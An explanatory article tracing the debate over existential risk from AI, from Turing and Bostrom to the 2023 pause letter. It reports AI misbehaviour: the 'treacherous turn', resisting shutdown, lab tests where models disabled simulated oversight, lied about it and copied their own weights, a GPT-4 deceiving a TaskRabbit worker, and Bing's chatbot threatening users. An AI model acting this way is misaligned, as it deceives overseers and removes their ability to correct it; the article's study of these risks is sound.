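# The public and industry debate over existential risk from AI, before and after ChatGPT

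## What is existential risk from AI, and what is in dispute?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of most of what its future could have held. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control long before anyone could build such a machine. Legislators and company boards now discuss the risk, as do researchers. People disagree about how capable AI will become. Even those who expect machines to outperform humans at nearly everything disagree about whether the machines would act against human interests and whether anyone could then stop them. Others object to the attention the question gets while AI is already causing more ordinary harms.

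### Existential risk, AGI and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover, and reserved "existential" for those that threaten everyone and allow no recovery. Such an event would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet this definition even if it killed no one, whereas one that collapsed after ten years would not, however terrible it was.

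Bostrom also meant risk relative to what people know at the time. Some builders of the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could be sure beforehand, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk. A person can likewise consider AI an existential risk while accepting that AI may never be able to cause an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) shows that the boundaries of the concept remain unsettled. One open question is whether a catastrophe means the loss of humanity's potential or the loss of expected value. If AI left a good future possible but extremely unlikely, humanity's potential would survive, but most of the expected value would be lost.

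Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. More precise definitions differ, and whether AGI already exists can depend on which one is used. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems of 2025 did not meet this standard, because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and theirs were uneven. Researchers at Google DeepMind divide AGI into levels. As Todd summarizes them in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI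 beats the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superintelligent one beats everybody.

Some prominent computer scientists thought as early as 2024 that language models had already reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. The question also matters commercially. Under the partnership Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

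Most warnings of extinction concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A much-discussed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called its result an "intelligence explosion". Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether the systems' research skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

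### From text prediction to agents

Large language models, which developers train to predict text, moved this debate out of philosophy. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During pre-training, software has the network predict vast quantities of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or arithmetic. Developers then refine the model by rewarding some outputs over others, such as answers that human raters prefer or mathematical solutions that pass an automatic check. They choose the data and the rewards, but they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour.

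GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent prose and could learn a simple task from a few examples, though unreliably. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 had succeeded at novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and wrote that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how that claim split the field. Even readers who rejected the claim could see that scaling up one general method had produced a much broader range of skills in three years. Before then, the case for machines overtaking people had relied heavily on comparisons between computers and brains.

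Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent can work through a plan with little supervision. Developers build agents by connecting a model to software tools that let it browse the web, run programs and keep notes. Agents matter to the argument for existential risk because the danger it describes comes from systems that pursue goals over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The report covers evidence up to December 2025, when agents still failed at long projects. By September 2026 Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, was describing "breathtaking leaps" within a year in the autonomy and hacking ability of frontier models, the most capable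 of their time.

### The argument, premise by premise

The standard case for existential risk from AI has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed people in most fields, including those that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. The goals of such systems may differ from those of the people who build and use them.
3. A system with different goals would have reasons to resist correction and to acquire power.
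4. It could succeed, and people could lose control of their future for good.

This is a short version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021). The full argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and covers the period up to 2070. Two of the premises state what the short version assumes: that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement or on a single system coming to dominate the world, so doubts about an intelligence explosion do not by themselves refute it.

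Carlsmith's reasons for thinking machines could surpass people are largely physical. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip completes about two billion cycles. The brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas engineers can enlarge a computer and copy its software. These differences make it unlikely that human ability is the upper limit, but they don't show how soon machines will exceed it or whether language models will be the ones to do so.

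The second premise concerns alignment. The *International AI Safety Report* defines this as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and describes two ways training can fail to produce it. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson even from a sound reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes an extreme case of misalignment, in which a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

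The philosopher David Thorstad's central objection to the argument for existential risk from AI is that it requires misalignment so severe that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already be misaligned. Some degree of misalignment is therefore almost certain, but misalignment that slight is almost harmless.

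The third premise usually rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. A system is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the goal and commands more resources. A system tasked with curing cancer cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, so it could resist shutdown without hating people or fearing death. Carlsmith argues that this makes the danger different from ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with conflicting goals might.

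Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this settles what an agent will do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because fairness, the law and the welfare of others also matter. Defenders of the argument could reply that a badly misaligned system might lack those scruples. The third premise therefore depends largely on the second, and anyone who thinks that training will give machines a reasonable range of values has grounds to doubt both.

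Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system that is able to undermine control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Researchers have observed parts of this ability in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and later made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it had been led to treat as its own weights to a new server. Because researchers set up these situations, and an instruction to reach a goal at all costs encourages such behaviour, the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted. According to the report, the systems of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of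 control.

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether people could regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while the international report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. They propose degrees of severity, ranging from deviations that people can easily contain, through "bounded" losses that they could reverse at great cost, to a "strict" loss that is permanent, such as extinction. A rogue system that crippled a country's power grid for a month could be a bounded disaster without threatening humanity's future.

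### Misuse and gradual disempowerment

Deliberate misuse is a separate danger, because the harmful goal belongs to a person and the AI does as that person asks. The most common example is a terrorist who uses AI to design or produce a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Making a system more faithful to its user's wishes would not prevent misuse and could make it worse. The defences are models that refuse harmful requests, security against model theft, and controls on dangerous materials. Most misuse, however deadly, would not meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because humanity would recover. Misuse and loss of control overlap if someone deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control.

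In another scenario, people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state without anyone misusing AI or any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that do not, and income stops flowing mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. People could stay rich in absolute terms but lose their say over where the economy goes or, at the extreme, become unable to afford land,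 energy or food.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, because each system in this scenario might do exactly what its owner wants. Their scenario rests on assumptions that a sudden takeover does not require, above all that voters and governments fail to intervene over a long period when they still could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, adds that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

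### Where the camps divide

People in the field use the term p(doom) for their estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The number means little without an outcome, a deadline and a condition. A 10% chance within a decade is a different claim from a 10% chance if somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods, and some people count only extinction as doom. Small differences over each premise can also produce a large difference in the overall estimate. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 53% overall, while someone who gives each 60% arrives at less than 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% at first and more than 10% a year later.

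Those who expect catastrophe by default, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, accept all four premises and think that present training methods make a fatal mismatch of goals close to certain. Those who think the risk is serious but manageable accept that machines may overtake people, but argue that the rest need not follow, because better training could prevent dangerous goals and monitoring could catch a system before it succeeded. Those who think the risk is remote mostly reject the first premise, at least for current technology, or the third. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, rejects the third, arguing that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. Those who regard the subject as a distraction often doubt the first premise too, but they mainly dispute the argument's unstated assumption that a speculative catastrophe should compete for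 attention with the harm AI does to people now.

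## How did the concern reach AI researchers before ChatGPT?

Most of the modern argument that AI poses an existential risk was in print by 1965, but AI researchers did not sign even a mild statement of it in any number until fifty years later.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951, Alan Turing warned of machines taking control in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He expected machines that learn from experience to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, partly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take over. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from that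 year, that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would use their advantage against anyone.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could lose control of machines even if the machines were no cleverer than they were. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described programs that learned to play checkers by adjusting how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener therefore rejected the popular reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. Programmers might eventually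 work out such a machine's strategy, but it acts so much faster than they do that they could understand it too late for the knowledge to be useful.

A machine's speed matters because it leaves people no chance to correct a badly chosen instruction. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that people need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. The second premise of the modern argument is that a system's goals may differ from its makers'. Wiener reached it while believing that the brain would stay ahead of machines at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time.

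The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

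Good was hopeful about this and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the paper's best-known sentence, he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations usually drop this condition. Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind. In biographical notes written for a 1998 award ceremony but not read aloud there, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

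No research field grew out of these texts, but isolated warnings continued to appear. One was *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in a Canadian AI magazine about how people could control a machine significantly more intelligent than themselves. Its example came from science fiction.

### From the Singularity Institute to *Superintelligence*

The first organisation devoted to the problem originally tried to bring about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to the institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes tax filings that gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving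 Artificial Intelligence", so the founders wanted a friendly system from the start. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that making it friendly was a hard problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to what people now call alignment.

The Singularity Institute dismissed the robot rebellion of films as science fiction. It warned instead that an AI system indifferent to people might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to live. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended this point to systems with almost any goal in *The Basic AI Drives*. The idea of instrumental convergence comes largely from that paper.

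Yudkowsky found an audience mostly outside universities. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the online community LessWrong. The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew technologists and investors, including founders and an early backer of the AI company DeepMind. AI researchers largely ignored the subject.

Nick Bostrom studied existential risk from AI at a university. Bostrom's 2002 paper defining existential risk was mostly about other dangers. Its rough ranking of the likeliest sudden routes to extinction put a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total existential risk below 25%, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. Like Good in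 1965, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help people survive the other dangers. Oxford established the Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom in 2005, and Cambridge established the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats AI as the central danger. Bostrom argues that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Combined with Omohundro's point, this means that a machine could seek the world's resources for a purpose nobody would endorse. Bostrom also explains why testing might not reveal this in time. While a system is still weak, it has reason to behave well whatever its goals, because people would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved. It might act on its real goal only once nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the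 "treacherous turn". If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about the most capable systems, which are the ones people would most need to test. But the argument assumes a system that understands its own situation and plans far ahead, and no system in 2014 came close to that. Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of defence, limiting what a system can do and shaping its goals, and expects the limits to hold only for a while.

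In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian wrote that little in *Superintelligence* was new, and that the book's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academia. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal Futures, also found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important, and Bill Gates recommended it. AI researchers were less receptive. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, endorsed the book, but according to *The Doomsday Invention*, many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. One reason was that the AI systems of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door.

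Two famous people from outside the field then brought the idea to the attention of the press. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The publicity probably made some researchers more defensive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought one-sided coverage of the risks was casting doubt on the whole field.

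### The open letter of January 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark looked for something both sides could sign. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, in 2014. In the first days of 2015, the institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico, along with economists, lawyers and risk specialists. The meeting was private, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

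The organisers circulated an open letter there, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It is four paragraphs long and contains neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence". It opens with the successes of AI in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, raises the hope of ending disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its most demanding line is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

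CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January 2015. By the time AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its Winter 2015 issue, nearly 7,000 people had signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was the first signatory listed. All three founders of DeepMind signed, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. The signatories also included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Etzioni.

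The letter's mild wording made that list possible. Somebody who thought talk of extinction absurd could still agree that AI systems, from self-driving cars to a superintelligence, should do what people want. Signing also gave researchers an answer to the headlines. Francesca Rossi, one of the first to sign, wanted everybody to know that AI researchers were thinking seriously about these concerns. Signing had no downside, because the letter called for more research, not a slowdown, and some signatories could hope to get money for that research. The signatures therefore don't show how many of these people believed in existential risk, and LeCun, who signed, became one of the best-known sceptics.

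The attached research priorities went further. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote them, and much of the document concerns near-term matters such as jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification
- validity, which means making sure that the specification captures what people want
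- security, which means protecting the system from attackers
- control, which means still being able to correct a system that turns out to be faulty

Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification, because it does exactly what its program specifies, but it would fail on validity. If nobody could stop it in time, it would also fail on control. The possibility that people could lose control to superintelligent systems appears only near the end of the document, with a quotation from Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and past president of the main American AI society, who had already voiced such concerns.

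Days after the letter came out, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million, most of it from Musk and the rest from the foundation Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Some grants funded work close to Bostrom's concerns, including a MIRI project on aligning superintelligent systems and a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Others went to less contentious topics, such as AI systems that explain their decisions, the effects of AI on the economy, and human control of weapons. The grants were tiny compared with what companies were spending on AI, but academics could now apply for money to work on the subject without having to say they feared extinction.

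The institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up a set of principles in stronger language. In one, they called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles.

### Russell, Ord and the effective altruists

Russell did more than anyone to restate the concern in the field's own terms. He argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the field defines its task wrongly, because researchers build machines that pursue a fixed objective and people are bad at specifying objectives. He compares humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. Gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and human intelligence now gives people control over other species.

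Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and that learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, which *Human Compatible* shows with a small calculation. A robot is thinking of booking a hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose the robot proposes the booking and lets the owner switch it off. There is a 40% chance that the value is negative, in which case the owner stops the robot and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that it is positive, with an average of +30. Deferring to the owner is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, which beats both alternatives. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, then

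E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so a machine never expects to lose by leaving the decision to a person who knows *U*. The result needs that last condition. If the owner often chooses badly, the robot may do better by ignoring the off switch, and a robot that is already sure of the owner's wishes gains nothing by asking. The calculation therefore shows what a safe design might look like and leaves open whether anyone can train a powerful system to have the right kind of uncertainty.

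In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. Ord also thought there was about a one in two chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which implies roughly a one in five chance of catastrophe if somebody builds such a system. Ord stresses that these estimates are personal judgements, made after careful thought. There are no past cases to check them against, but they gave people outside the field a figure to quote.

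Ord was also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It focused on global poverty at first, but many members came to think that AI deserved priority because the stakes were so large and so few people were working on the problem. Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that even a 1% chance of existential disaster would merit serious attention, and anyone who counts the interests of all future generations will find it hard to rank another cause higher. Critics of the movement object that this reasoning lets a guess about a small probability outweigh nearly any present suffering.

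In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long case against giving money to the Singularity Institute. Four years later, as head of the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, he made AI risk a major priority. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and investors with ties to the movement backed Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. This funding let people make careers of work that universities and governments hardly paid for, but it also left the field dependent on the judgement of a few wealthy people.

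### Was GPT-2 too dangerous to publish?

In February 2019, researchers first argued over whether a language model was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI, whose founders had started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in a plausible style. AI researchers normally published their models, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version, citing the risk that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was worried about misuse and did not suggest that GPT-2 could escape anyone's control.

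Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its results. Others suspected a publicity stunt because journalists had seen the model before most scientists could. OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment. It argued that more dangerous models would come, and that the field should practise deciding what to publish before it had to.

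OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics could conclude that the fuss had been needless, and OpenAI could conclude that the delay had given people time to study the model and build detectors. The lack of visible misuse fits either view, but the copy showed that a company withholding a model of that size could expect a head start of only some months. In 2020, OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3 and let customers use it through the company's servers, which was safer and easier to charge for.

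### Mid-2022

Governments had barely noticed the subject by the middle of 2022, though Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 included a sentence on taking the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, estimated that a few hundred people in the world were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and that spending on the problem had come to about $50 million in 2020, when companies were putting billions into making AI more capable. In a survey in the summer of 2022, 69% of the AI researchers who answered thought society should give safety research a higher priority. MIRI's leaders had concluded in 2020 that neither their existing lines of research nor the rest of the field was likely to succeed in time.

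## How did ChatGPT and GPT-4 turn it into a public argument in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a request and get an answer. Exactly six months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the arguments people made during those six months came from Wiener, Good and Bostrom, but the public could now try the technology for themselves.

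### A chatbot anyone could try

The model behind ChatGPT was an improved version of GPT-3, which software developers had been using since 2020, so the technology alone does not explain the reaction. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) attribute the reaction partly to ChatGPT's ease of use. Arguments about AI had been abstract for most people, who could now form an opinion from how the chatbot answered their own questions. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had caused less discussion. They suggest this was because more jobs involve writing than drawing, readers struggle to tell a machine's text from a person's, and Microsoft's backing made ChatGPT look like a serious product. They consider these reasons likely but did not test them.

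One study examined who discussed ChatGPT and when, using 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people in 117 countries posted about it in its first two months. People in technical jobs such as programming tended to join early and approve of it. People who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The overall tone became more negative mainly because sceptics arrived, while early users mostly kept their opinions. ChatGPT's first effect was therefore to bring new people into the discussion. The study measured attitudes to ChatGPT in general, so it cannot show how many newcomers feared extinction rather than losing their jobs.

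Fear was also common in the press. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, collected 91 articles mentioning ChatGPT from the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail and from The Economist, up to 20 May 2023. Of the 55 that touched on education, 19 contained a theme Pedersen calls "vulnerability, fear, and existential risk", and 18 dealt with job losses. The sample is small, and the theme covers everyday anxieties as well as fears about the end of humanity. Pedersen also noticed that scientists and company heads were expressing alarm about their own inventions. In 2014, the famous people warning about AI had been Musk and Hawking, whom AI researchers could dismiss as outsiders.

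Competition between companies added to the alarm. Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing in February 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Google declared a "code red" and sped up its internal reviews. Bing's chatbot soon threatened users and called them liars when it was wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, along with a safety document describing how testers had prompted the model to trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. This gave campaigners a concrete example of a machine deceiving a person.

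### The pause letter

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies would not agree. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

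"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued for a pause on the grounds that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilisation, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit how fast computing power grows. The letter replied, "That point is now." It did not use the word "extinction".

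The proposal covered only the largest training runs, not other research or existing products. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a measure, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so outsiders could not have known what the limit was. The institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on rules, though those biologists did not have to worry about losing a market to one another.

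Bengio and Russell signed, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The prominent names included three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000. Some early signatures were false, which embarrassed the organisers but cast little doubt on the main names. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, impostors had signed as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The institute said somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, when the list was still open to abuse. It removed the false names, stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked them, and confirmed the prominent ones directly.

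A more serious objection came from researchers whose work the drafters had cited. The first item in the letter's notes was *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, the paper's listed authors, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks that identify machine-made media, but accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of promoting longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions today. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer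 for what their products do, and a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists.

Gebru and colleagues went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, since its drafters had warned about propaganda and called for legal liability. They were right that it did not mention the exploitation of workers or the taking of data. They also had good reason to object that the drafters had cited their paper to support a sentence about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", because the paper's warnings did not depend on machines being intelligent. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that a citation meant only that the person cited endorsed that sentence, but Gebru and her colleagues rejected the sentence itself. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the drafters had cited, thought AI could contribute to an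 existential catastrophe without reaching human-level intelligence, for example by distorting decisions about nuclear war.

Many signatories didn't fear extinction either. MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories that spring, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 people. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that most did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to companies releasing products they did not understand, which he called "bad engineering". Others worried about scams, weapons or the concentration of power. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, thought even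 a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

The students heard only from signatories who chose to reply, so their study cannot show what share of all signatories held each view. It does show that signing did not necessarily mean sharing the institute's fears. In 2015 the institute had won over sceptics with wording almost nobody could object to, but this time people signed a text they partly disagreed with because they wanted the attention of companies, regulators and the public.

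### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that researchers could not learn from failed attempts, as scientists normally do, because the first failure with a superhuman system would kill them. He also thought that making such a system safe might take decades, so a six-month pause would achieve little.

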